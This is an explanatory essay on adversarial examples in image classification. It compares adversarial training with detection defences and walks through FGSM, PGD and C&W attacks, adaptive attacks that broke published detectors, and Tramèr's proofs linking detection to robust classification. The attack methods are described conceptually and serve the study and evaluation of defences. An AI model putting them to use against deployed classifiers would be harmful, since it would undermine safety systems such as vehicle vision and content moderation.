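# Adversarial training and adversarial example detection: are they one defence?

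## Adversarial examples and the two ways of defending against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in image classification, where a neural network assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An attacker alters a correctly classified picture too slightly for a person to notice, and the network assigns the altered copy to a different class, often with high confidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats this as a practical security problem. Its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites stop signs that classifiers mistook for speed limit signs and altered images that caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes.

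There are two families of defence against adversarial examples. Adversarial training changes the classifier by training it on attacked images with their correct labels until it classifies them correctly. Detection adds a rule that tries to recognise attacked images and refuse them. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) places the two at different stages: adversarial training while developers are still building the model, and detection once the model is in use and the defender controls only what goes into it. Both face the same attacker and the same small changes to images, so they might be called two sides of one defence. That phrase can mean several things, and we need exact definitions to tell them apart.

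### Perturbation budgets and attacks

The usual definition limits how far the attacker may move the input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an altered input x′ that lies within a small distance ε of the original x and that the model misclassifies. The distance is the length of the change, measured by a norm, and a change that stays within ε is called a norm-bounded perturbation.

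The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any value. A colour image typically stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each number change by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe this budget as a limit on each pixel, with no cap on how many pixels change. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 values, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

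The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 limit applies to the image as a whole. On CIFAR-10 a common limit is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker could use all of it to shift one colour value by half its range, or spread it evenly and shift all 3,072 values by a little over 2 steps each. Shifting every value by the full 8 steps would give an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far over the limit. A robustness figure therefore means little unless its norm and ε are also given.

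Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes matter using only a weighted sum. Suppose a model's score adds up n input values, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n. This change grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large for an image even when ε is small.

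Three attacks recur throughout the literature:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, works out once which direction of change at each pixel raises the classifier's error, and moves every pixel that way by the full budget.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one.
- C&W, the attack of Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong class.

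FGSM is the weakest of these attacks because its inventors designed it for speed. Norm budgets are also a weakness, since a real attacker need not stay within them. Carlini and colleagues call the setting highly limited but defend it on the grounds that a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ, its internal numbers, to reduce the loss L, which measures how wrong the network's answer is for an image x with correct label y. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst altered copy of x instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective in the form that the field still uses:

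min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. If the whole expression came close to zero, essentially no perturbation within the budget would fool the network.

In each training step on CIFAR-10, the training program takes a batch of labelled images. For each image, it picks a random starting point within the budget of 8/255 and runs seven steps of PGD against the current network. It keeps the original label because an altered image of a frog still shows a frog. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered batch. Since this changes the network slightly, the program has to search for attacks afresh for the next batch.

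The program improves the weights against only one attack per image, although the objective concerns all of them. Danskin's theorem justifies this under smoothness conditions, where a weight change that reduces the loss at the worst perturbation also reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks violate those conditions and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss fell steadily in practice. The strength of the inner attack mattered a great deal. Networks they trained on FGSM images at the larger budgets learned to handle FGSM images but had no resistance to PGD.

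An ordinary training update needs one pass forwards and backwards through the network, but an adversarial update with seven attack steps needs eight, so adversarial training takes roughly eight times as much computation. It also needs bigger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up assigning every image to the same class. Later variants have kept the attack steps, which take most of the computation. The popular variant TRADES adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on the clean and altered copies, with a coefficient that sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. *SORA* (2026), a paper about reducing the computation needed for adversarial training, runs TRADES with ten attack steps per update. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports a training method that takes about a third less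 time per pass over the data than a strengthened TRADES.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, against 95.2% after ordinary training, and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. Robustness has improved a good deal since then. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 adversarially trained models published up to 2024, the most robust of which reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. But the adversarially trained models were still less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same or a closely related design, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at that budget and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

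The size of the loss depends on the method as well as the task. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) is about models that work out where a photograph was taken. Plain adversarial training lowered the clean performance of two such models by 9.5 and 6.9 points after only three passes over the data. The paper's modified method achieved most of the robustness that plain training eventually reached, and lowered clean performance by less than five points.

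### What a detector adds

A detector is a rule that flags an input as attacked, so that the system refuses to answer. It can be a second neural network trained on clean and attacked images, or a statistical test on the classifier's internal features. It can also use the margin, the gap between the classifier's scores for its chosen class and the runner-up. Some designs build refusal into the classifier as a reject option, an extra output for declining to give a class. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) explain that adversarial training aims to predict the correct class of an attacked image, while detection aims to predict that the image is attacked.

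When a system refuses to classify an image, what happens next depends on the application. A content-moderation service can send the image to a human reviewer, while a moving car has to fall back on other sensors or slow down. Researchers usually count refusing an attacked image as a success and refusing a clean one as an error. This scoring is appropriate if the attacker wants a wrong answer, but an attacker who only wants the system to stop answering gains from every refusal, and the scoring doesn't count that as a loss.

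Most detectors give each input a suspicion score and flag those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive rate, the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs that it flags. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that two early detectors could flag 70% of attacked CIFAR-10 images only by also flagging 40% of clean ones. If a service received 100,000 images, 100 of them attacked, such a detector would catch 70 attacks and reject almost 40,000 clean images.

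For this reason Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. Many papers report the AUC instead, which is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one. It averages over all thresholds, including those nobody would deploy.

### Scoring the two together

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run strong attacks and report the share of inputs still classified correctly. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack could find errors that the others missed. A certified figure rests on a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget.

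For a defence with a detector, the measure is robust accuracy with detection. Tramèr (2022) defines it in terms of the corresponding error rate in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. An image counts as a success if the system classifies the clean version correctly and, for every perturbed version, either classifies it correctly or rejects it. The condition on clean images rules out the trivial defence of rejecting every input.

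For a set of images that the system handles correctly when clean, with one attacked copy of each, the score splits into two parts:

system robust accuracy = classifier's robust accuracy + share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the detector flags

The second term leaves out flags on attacked images that the classifier got right, because those images already count as successes without the detector. For example, suppose the classifier gets 500 of 1,000 attacked images right, and two detectors each flag 300 of the 1,000.

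| | Detector that catches errors | Detector that flags correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among the 500 images the classifier got wrong | 300 | 0 |
| Flags among the 500 images it got right | 0 | 300 |
| True-positive rate, all attacked images | 30% | 30% |
| True-positive rate, only images that fooled the classifier | 60% | 0% |
| System robust accuracy | 80% | 50% |

The two detectors have the same true-positive rate over all attacked images. But one raises the system's score from 50% to 80%, while the other leaves the score unchanged and makes the service worse by turning 300 correct answers into refusals.

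This distinction hardly matters on an ordinary classifier, because a strong attack fools it on nearly every image, so nearly every attacked image is worth flagging. But an adversarially trained classifier may still classify about half or more of the attacked images correctly, and a detector can have a high true-positive rate on those images. Papers that report a detector's results on such a classifier should therefore state which images they count.

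Few detection papers report the combined score, so Tramèr uses a bound that can be computed from published figures alone. The system's error is at most the sum of the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate (the share of attacked inputs that the detector lets through) and the classifier's error on clean images. The bound is pessimistic because one image can count towards several of these terms. It is even looser with an adversarially trained classifier, because it counts every attacked image that passes the detector as an error, even if the classifier gets it right. The error-catching detector in the table lets 70% of attacked images through, so the best score the bound could guarantee is 30%, while the true score is 80%.

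### Fixed and adaptive attacks

All these figures depend on what the attacker knows. A fixed attack targets only the classifier. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the whole defence, including the detector, to search for an image that both fools the classifier and passes the detector.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. One detector was a network trained with an extra class for attacked images. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, it flagged 98.5% of images made with their C&W attack when the attack was not designed to evade detection. When they aimed the same attack at the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker who knew about them. They concluded that no known intrinsic property separates attacked images from natural ones.

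The gap arises because a fixed attack searches only for a wrong class and stops wherever it finds one, so its images tend to share traces of the search. A detector can learn those traces, and testing it with the same attack then confirms that it has learned them. But a robust defence must hold for every image within the budget, including the enormous number that the fixed attack never reaches. An attack that also tries to evade the detector finds its images among these. Carlini and colleagues therefore judged evaluation against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility".

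An adaptive attack can still be weak. Another of the ten detectors ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged images if the answers varied. It still detected 60% of the attacked images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, and an evaluation that stopped there would have reported a fairly good defence. They worked out why the attack had failed and designed another, which succeeded 98% of the time. This detector did force larger changes to the images than the others, and they considered it the only one of the ten not completely broken. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later reported tailored attacks on thirteen more defences. It did not dismiss the techniques behind them, but argued that only a strong adaptive evaluation can show that they help.

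An adaptive attack can reduce the detector's term in the combined score to zero. In the example above, an attacker who learned to get all 300 caught images past the detector would bring the system from 80% back to 50%. The score could fall no further, provided that the 50% is the classifier's true robust accuracy, because the classifier would still label those images correctly under every allowed perturbation. An ordinary classifier offers no such minimum, so a system built on one depends entirely on its detector.

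### Three readings of "two sides of one defence"

The phrase may mean that the two tasks are equally hard, so that anyone who could solve one could solve the other. The natural evidence for this would be a theorem showing how to turn any robust detector into a comparably robust classifier, and back again. Tramèr proves a version that allows a factor of two in the budget and unlimited computing time. The evidence against would be a detector that survives strong adaptive attacks at budgets where no classifier comes close to matching it. A high detection rate against fixed attacks would not count, because it does not measure the worst case, which is what the theorem covers.

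It may instead mean that one training procedure yields both defences. *GAT* (2019) tries to get both detection and robust classification from a single adversarial training procedure, *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) applies adversarial training to the detector, and *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* applies it to a classifier that may abstain. Getting both abilities from a single network would show a closer connection than using the same procedure on two separate networks, which shows only that the procedure is general. Either result has to hold up against adaptive attacks, and a single network also has to keep the robust accuracy that adversarial training would have given it without detection.

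The two may also work better together. A test of this would run the same detector, at the same false-positive rate, on an ordinary classifier and on an adversarially trained one, with little else changed and with adaptive attacks on each complete system. The combination has to improve on the adversarially trained classifier alone by more than it loses by rejecting clean images, and it also has to beat the detector on the ordinary classifier. *Attack as Defense* (2021) reports that the success rate of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 72% to 0% against a detector used with adversarial training. The defence also included a second detector for large changes, so those two numbers alone don't show which component caused the drop. The same paper warns that many defences are less robust when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training alone.

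## The same attacked examples with two different labels

The simplest way to turn one defence into the other is to relabel the attacked images. Adversarial training labels each attacked image with its correct class. Training on the same images labelled "attack" instead produces a detector. Two groups built detectors this way in 2017, and Carlini and Wagner defeated both later that year.

### An extra class and a separate network

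In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network on MNIST, attacked its training images, and put all the altered copies into a new eleventh class. They then trained a new network on all eleven classes, with two clean images for every attacked one. Suppose an attack makes the ordinary network classify a 7 as a 1. Adversarial training would label the altered image "7", while this method labels it "attack".

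Grosse and colleagues attacked the finished network with FGSM and with JSMA, a slower method that changes influential pixels one by one. They counted every attacked image, whether or not it would have fooled an ordinary classifier. The network put at least 99.8% of FGSM images and 83.8% of JSMA images into the attack class, and it classified almost all the remaining JSMA images as the wrong digit. It flagged about 0.5% of clean images, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

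FGSM is an easy test for such a network because it pushes an image away from its correct class without targeting another, so the image can land in the attack class. JSMA, which targeted a particular digit in these tests, succeeded more often. On a collection of Android apps, where the task was to detect malware, the extra class did not lower JSMA's success rate, but the attack had to change about 5.8 of an app's recorded features instead of 2.3.

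Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier as it was and trained a second network to tell clean images from attacked ones. They attacked the classifier's training images with FGSM, labelled the originals 0 and the altered copies 1, and trained the second network on both. It was more than 99% accurate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs. Like Grosse and colleagues, they changed the labelling step of adversarial training, but they also changed which network learns from the attacked images. A separate network is practical because a developer can add it to a classifier already in use.

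Gong and colleagues considered an attacker who knew about the detector. They took images that already fooled the classifier and altered them again, with the same kind of fast gradient method, to get them past the detector. The detector still flagged all of them, probably because the second alteration left the same traces as the first. When they altered clean images in this way, the detector flagged nearly all of those too. This would help an attacker who only wants the system to refuse images, but they did not see it as a problem because their aim was to block attacks.

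They also found that the detector could miss changes smaller than those it was trained on. One version, trained on CIFAR-10 images altered with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 (close to the usual 8/255), flagged practically every image altered by 0.03 or more, but only 0.3% of images altered by 0.01. Smaller changes fool a classifier less often, but the budget still allows them.

Detectors could also fail on attacks they had not been trained on. Gong and colleagues found that detectors trained on FGSM images did poorly on JSMA images, and vice versa. Training on a mixture restored accuracy to over 99% on both. On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues found this failure in only one direction. A network trained on JSMA images flagged 97% of FGSM images at a budget of 0.275, but one trained on FGSM images misclassified 90% of JSMA images.

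### Carlini and Wagner's re-evaluation

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt both detectors and confirmed that they caught nearly all FGSM and JSMA images. They then trained them on images from their own, stronger C&W attack. Even with this better training, the separate network failed against an adaptive attack on MNIST just as the extra class did:

| Defence | Ordinary C&W images detected | Success of the adaptive attack | Average ℓ2 size of the change |
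|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.05 |
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | 98.5% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | 98% | 100% | 2.31 |

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. A change of length 2.05 spread evenly over them shifts each pixel by about 7.3% of the brightness range, and a change of length 2.31 shifts each by about 8.3%. The detectors therefore forced the attacker to alter each image only slightly more.

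Carlini and Wagner could use their existing attack against the extra-class design, because the detector is just one of the network's outputs. They ran it on the defended network with one of the ten digits as the target. For the design with a separate detector network, they combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with eleven classes and attacked that. This in effect converted the second design into the first, so the separate network makes little difference to an attacker who knows about it.

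These two detectors also flagged 40% of clean images on CIFAR-10, even before anyone tried to evade them. To get past them, the adaptive attack needed changes less than 5% larger than on an undefended network. Gong and colleagues had reported over 99% accuracy on the same dataset, but they used FGSM, whose images are much easier to detect.

The attacker does not need a copy of the detector either. Grosse and colleagues tested this case by training a stand-in network with its own extra class and making JSMA images against it. Only about 6.7% of those images fooled the real network. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their stronger attack and gave the attacker less information, since the stand-in learned from a different half of the training data. Their images fooled the defended network 98% of the time, the same rate at which images made this way fooled an undefended network, and the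 changes were only 4% larger than those used against the undefended network. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks, which include C&W, defeat their method, but added that these attacks take more computation.

Carlini and Wagner also tested a detector by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues. Like Gong and colleagues' detector, it learns from labelled attacks, but it takes the classifier's internal features as input instead of the image. It caught 99% of images from the simple attacks. Against ordinary C&W images on CIFAR-10, the best version they could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images. The adaptive attack also defeated it, though the changes had to be 34% larger, which was still too small to see.

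### Why the new label was not enough

It would be easy to blame these failures on the label. But the detectors also differ from adversarial training in when the program makes its attacks. Write δ₀ for the perturbation that an attack finds against the original, undefended network. Leaving aside the mixing ratio, the extra-class network then trains on this objective:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + L(θ, x + δ₀, "attack") ]

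The perturbation δ₀ stays fixed as the weights θ change, whereas adversarial training searches for a new perturbation before every update. Once the extra-class network classifies the stored images correctly, its loss is low and further training changes it little, even if it still misclassifies other perturbations of the same images.

Fresh attacks are not enough if they are weak, as Mądry and colleagues found with FGSM. Carlini and Wagner's rebuilt detectors had the opposite problem, because they were trained with a strong attack but on a fixed set of images. Of these methods, only adversarial training with PGD used attacks that were both strong and fresh. The experiments differ in other ways, so they do not isolate the effect of fresh attacks. But Gong and colleagues also tried the adversarial training of the time, and it failed on smaller changes and unfamiliar attacks much as their detector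 did, so correct labels did not protect a network trained on too narrow a set of attacks.

The label does affect where the network's boundaries lie. Training with the correct label teaches the network to give x and x + δ the same answer, which pushes the boundaries between classes away from x. If x + δ₀ is labelled "attack" instead, the network must learn to separate it from x, so a new boundary has to run between them, inside the budget. In Gong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, that boundary typically lay between changes of 0.01 and 0.03. Images with smaller changes passed as clean, and a modest change to a clean image was enough to make the network refuse it.

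A system with such a boundary could still be secure if the classifier were correct on everything that the detector lets through. An ordinary classifier cannot meet this condition, because even small changes fool it. This is a reason to use both labels in one system, with the correct class for images close to the original and refusal for those further away.

Researchers have since moved away from fixed attacks in two ways. The detector in *KoALA* (2025) does not train on attacked images. Other detectors, such as the one in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026), train on attacks regenerated against them in each round. About 57% of adaptive ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 still got past that detector at a false-positive rate of about 5%. Tramèr has also audited 14 published detectors by working out what their claims would imply if they held against every attack within the budget.

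### Network intrusion detection

Training on fixed attacks with an extra label is still used outside image classification. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested it on network intrusion detection, where a model classifies each record of summarised network traffic as normal or malicious. An adversarial example here is a malicious record altered so that the model classifies it as normal.

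Alatawi made one set of altered records by using eight methods, including FGSM, PGD and two versions of C&W, against a single neural network. Fifteen kinds of model classified an average of 56% of these records as normal (41% according to the paper's abstract). Alatawi then retrained the models with three labels, normal, attack and adversarial, and the average fell to 25%. An ensemble of tree-based models with the same three labels classified only 3% as normal.

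The averages combine very different results for different attacks. After training with three labels, 3% of FGSM records and 5% of PGD records got through, compared with 39% from the ℓ∞ version of C&W and 44% from ZOO, which estimates a model's gradients by querying it. Ordinary ensembles that had never seen an altered record were a better defence against ℓ∞ C&W, letting through only 9% of its records.

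The attacker in these tests did not know about the defence. Every altered record came from an attack on the one undefended network, and the same eight methods produced both the training and the test records. Alatawi also trained a model to identify which method had produced each altered record, and it was right 97% of the time. The methods evidently leave recognisable traces, so a model could do well on this test by learning them, as the 2017 detectors did.

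The experiment also cannot show whether the new label was better than the correct one. An altered malicious record is still malicious, so adversarial training would label it "attack". Alatawi compared models trained with the "adversarial" label with models that had seen no altered records. Training on the same records with the label "attack" might have brought a similar improvement, especially since the success rate counts only records classified as normal and so doesn't distinguish between the two labels.

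### Particle physics

*Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) compares the two labels. Particle physicists train classifiers on simulated collisions and apply them to real ones. They first check that the simulation matches reality in the distribution of each measured quantity and in the correlations between pairs of quantities. The paper's attack, CONSERVAttack, alters simulated events so that a classifier changes its answer while the distributions and correlations stay nearly the same. These limits apply to the dataset as a whole, so the attack has no norm budget for a single event.

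One of their tasks was to separate events that contain a Higgs boson from background events, using 30 quantities per event. They trained ten networks of the same design from different random starting weights, and tested the defences mainly on events altered to fool other networks in the group. About 70% of the altered events changed an undefended network's answer.

For adversarial training, they kept the correct labels and retrained each network in ten rounds, adding newly altered events to the training set each time. This reduced the share of successful alterations to about 20% on average over the rounds, or 15% if they picked the best round for each network. For detection, they trained a separate network to tell altered events from clean ones, as Gong and colleagues had done, and discarded the altered events it caught. Only 5–8% of alterations then succeeded.

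The detector outperformed adversarial training, but only a weak form of it. In every round, the new events came from attacks on the initial network, not the retrained one, so both defences learned from attacks on an undefended classifier. The comparison doesn't show whether the detector would also outperform adversarial training that generates new attacks against the retrained network in each round.

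The scoring also favours the detector. An adversarially trained network has to classify an altered event correctly, while a detector only has to reject it. The share of successful alterations leaves out the clean events that the detector rejects. Bechtle and colleagues describe this loss as negligible, but on their other task, telling apart two kinds of particle jets, the detector accepted only about 80% of clean events at its stricter settings. Clean events also set off false alarms in several of the ten detectors at once more often than chance would explain.

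They built a toy example with only two quantities per event to see how the detector works. The detector caught 57% of altered events and wrongly flagged 21% of clean ones. The attack had moved many background events into the middle of the region where the genuine signal lies, so the detector could catch them only by rejecting genuine signal as well. With 30 quantities, an altered event can look normal in each quantity and each pair but still be unusual in a more complex combination. They believe their detector picks up such combinations.

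None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. Bechtle and colleagues first tried attacks with full knowledge of the target network, and found it very hard to build networks that withstood them. They argue that a less informed attack is more realistic for physics, because simulation errors are not designed to fool a classifier. That is a fair argument for catching accidental errors, but they also want to use the share of alterations that the detector misses to estimate an upper bound on the error from hidden flaws in the simulation. An upper bound has to cover the alterations that the detector is worst at catching, and these attacks were not designed to find them.

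## Tramèr's proof that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Carlini and Wagner had to design an attack for each detector they defeated, so their results left open whether the next detector might withstand attack. Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector that withstands every attack that changes the input by up to a given amount could use it to build a classifier that is robust to changes of up to half that amount.

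The paper opens with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Defence B can also reject images, and has 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. The best classifier at the time reached about 79% at 4/255, so most researchers would immediately doubt defence A. Defence B is harder to judge, because researchers tend to think detection is easier and have few trusted detection results for comparison. Tramèr proved that the two claims are equivalent if computing time is unlimited.

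### Robust risk with and without detection

The theorems use risk, the share of inputs that a system gets wrong, instead of accuracy. A classifier's robust risk is therefore 100% minus its robust accuracy:

robust risk at ε = E [ max over d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{ f(x̂) ≠ y } ]

Here f is the classifier, x a clean image with correct class y, x̂ an altered copy, and d the distance between the two images. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An image x therefore counts as an error if f misclassifies even one x̂.

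With detection, the system may also answer ⊥, which means that it rejects the image:

robust risk with detection at ε = E [ max over d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ]

This error rate is 100% minus the robust accuracy with detection. A system is robust on x if x does not count as an error in this rate. In the theorems, "detector" means the complete system, including the classifier.

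### From a detector to a classifier

Theorem 4 starts from a detector whose risk on clean images is α and whose robust risk with detection at ε is β. It yields a classifier whose risk on clean images is at most α and whose robust risk at ε/2 is at most β. Given an image x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a class, the classifier gives the same class.
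2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and gives the class of that image.
3. If no such image exists, it guesses.

To see why this works, suppose the inputs are numbers on a line. The only clean inputs are 0, in class A, and 10, in class B, and the budget ε is 8. The attacker can move 0 to anything from −8 to 8, and 10 to anything from 2 to 18. The number 5 could have come from either, so no classifier can be robust at 8. But a detector can be robust at 8 if it answers A below 2, answers B above 8, and rejects everything from 2 to 8. It classifies both clean inputs correctly, and no allowed change to either one makes it give the wrong class.

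Theorem 4 turns this detector into a classifier that is robust at distance 4. If the attacker moves 0 to 4, the detector rejects 4, so the classifier searches from 0 to 8. The only numbers accepted there are below 2, and the detector correctly labels them all A. If the attacker moves 10 to 6, the search runs from 2 to 10 and the only accepted numbers are labelled B. The number 5 is ambiguous because a search from 1 to 9 finds both classes, but 5 is five steps from either clean input, which is outside the smaller budget of 4.

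The general proof takes any clean image x on which the detector is robust at ε, and any altered copy x̂ within ε/2 of it. If the detector accepts x̂, it must give the correct class, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other accepted image x′ first. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′:

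d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within the detector's budget around x, which means the detector must either reject x′ or label it correctly. It did not reject x′, so its label is correct. The classifier therefore answers correctly on every x̂, and it can fail only on images where the detector was not robust.

The theorem does not cover patch attacks, in which the attacker pastes a small pattern onto part of the image, because its proof relies on the triangle inequality. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and that measure does not obey the inequality. If the attacker pastes a 50-pixel patch in one corner and the classifier's search changes 50 pixels in the opposite corner, the two changes together are not a 100-pixel patch. A detector that is robust to single patches therefore has no guarantee on such an image. The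 same proof would turn a detector that withstands two patches at once into a classifier that withstands one.

### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, Theorem 5 shows how to turn a classifier with robust risk β at ε/2 into a detector whose robust risk with detection is at most β at ε. The detector runs the classifier on x̂, then searches the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the classifier puts in a different class. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise, it returns the classifier's answer.

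On the number line, a classifier that answers A below 5 and B from 5 upwards is robust at distance 4 for both clean inputs, 0 and 10. The detector built from it rejects every number from 1 up to but not including 9, because each is within 4 of a number that the classifier labels differently. It still accepts 0 and 10. If an attacker moves 0 by up to 8, the result is either labelled A or rejected.

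For the general case, suppose the detector accepted some x̂ within ε of x and gave it a wrong class. Then the classifier gives that wrong class to every image within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x and x̂. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust on x, contrary to assumption.

This proof requires a midpoint to exist, which the triangle inequality alone does not guarantee. Tramèr states the theorem for an arbitrary metric, but some metrics have no midpoints. In a space of just two points at distance 1, nothing lies halfway between them, and the theorem fails for ε = 1. Midpoints always exist under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, so the gap does not affect image classifiers.

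The detector withstands larger perturbations than the classifier it is built from, but it has lower clean accuracy. It accepts a clean image only if the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within ε/2 of it, so the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. The classifier behind the 79% figure came from Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), whose best CIFAR-10 networks without external data classify about 88.5% of clean images correctly. A detector built from it would still score 79% at 8/255, but it would reject roughly one in ten of the clean images that the classifier gets right. The construction in Theorem 4 loses no clean accuracy, because its classifier copies the detector's answer whenever the detector accepts.

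Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, generalised Theorem 5 for two-class tasks and showed that the factor of two cannot be improved in the worst case. The number line shows why. If the clean input of class B stood at 8 instead of 10, an attacker with a budget of 8 could turn the input 0 into a genuine clean example of B. No detector could accept the clean example and reject the attacked one, because the two would be identical. A classifier would fail at half that budget, because an input of 4 could have come from either clean input.

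They also object that the definition lets a system reject even the slightest alteration without penalty. They tested this with CCAT, a method for training classifiers that reject uncertain inputs. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, it scored 75.5% robust accuracy with detection and rejected only 1.8% of clean images. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, an attacker could make it reject the image with a change no larger than 0.02, a twentieth of that budget.

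Their theorem replaces this with a stricter requirement. The system must correctly classify every image altered by up to a fraction a of the budget ε, and may reject only images altered by more. With the best choice of rejection region, a classifier that is robust at (1 + a)/2 times ε is enough to build such a system. When a is 0, this is Tramèr's ε/2. With a budget of 8, a system that must answer correctly for changes up to 4 needs a classifier that is robust at 6, and a system that may never reject an altered image needs one that is robust at 8. The advantage of detection comes entirely from being allowed to reject small changes, and it shrinks steadily as a increases.

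### The parallel with error-correcting codes

Engineers have known for decades that the same factor of two appears in codes that protect messages against transmission errors. A simple code sends each bit three times, so 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. If one bit flips and 000 arrives as 001, the receiver can detect the error, because 001 is not a valid codeword, and correct it by choosing the nearest codeword, 000. If two bits flip and 011 arrives, the receiver still detects the error, but the nearest codeword is now 111, which is wrong. If all three bits flip, the receiver detects nothing. The code therefore detects up to two errors and corrects one.

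In Tramèr's analogy, a clean image is a codeword and an adversarial example is a message with errors. A receiver can detect the errors if there are too few to turn one codeword into another. To correct them, the receiver needs the message to stay closer to the original codeword than to any other, which allows only half as many errors. The classifier in Theorem 4 resembles a receiver who looks for the nearest codeword.

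The analogy is limited because nobody chooses where photographs of cats and dogs lie in the space of images, whereas an engineer chooses the codewords and can place them far apart. The receiver also has a list of the codewords, but a vision system has no list of clean images. The classifier in Theorem 4 has to use the detector instead, so it needs a search.

### Does the intractable search matter?

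For CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 4/255, the search can cover up to about 10^2931 images, because each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to nine settings. No known method searches such a space efficiently for an arbitrary neural network. The constructions in both theorems are therefore impractical, and Tramèr presents them as a way to check claims.

Neither construction needs more training data, however, because both use the original detector or classifier unchanged and only add computation when a new image arrives. Detection and classification are therefore equally hard, up to the factor of two, when measured by sample complexity, the number of training examples a task requires.

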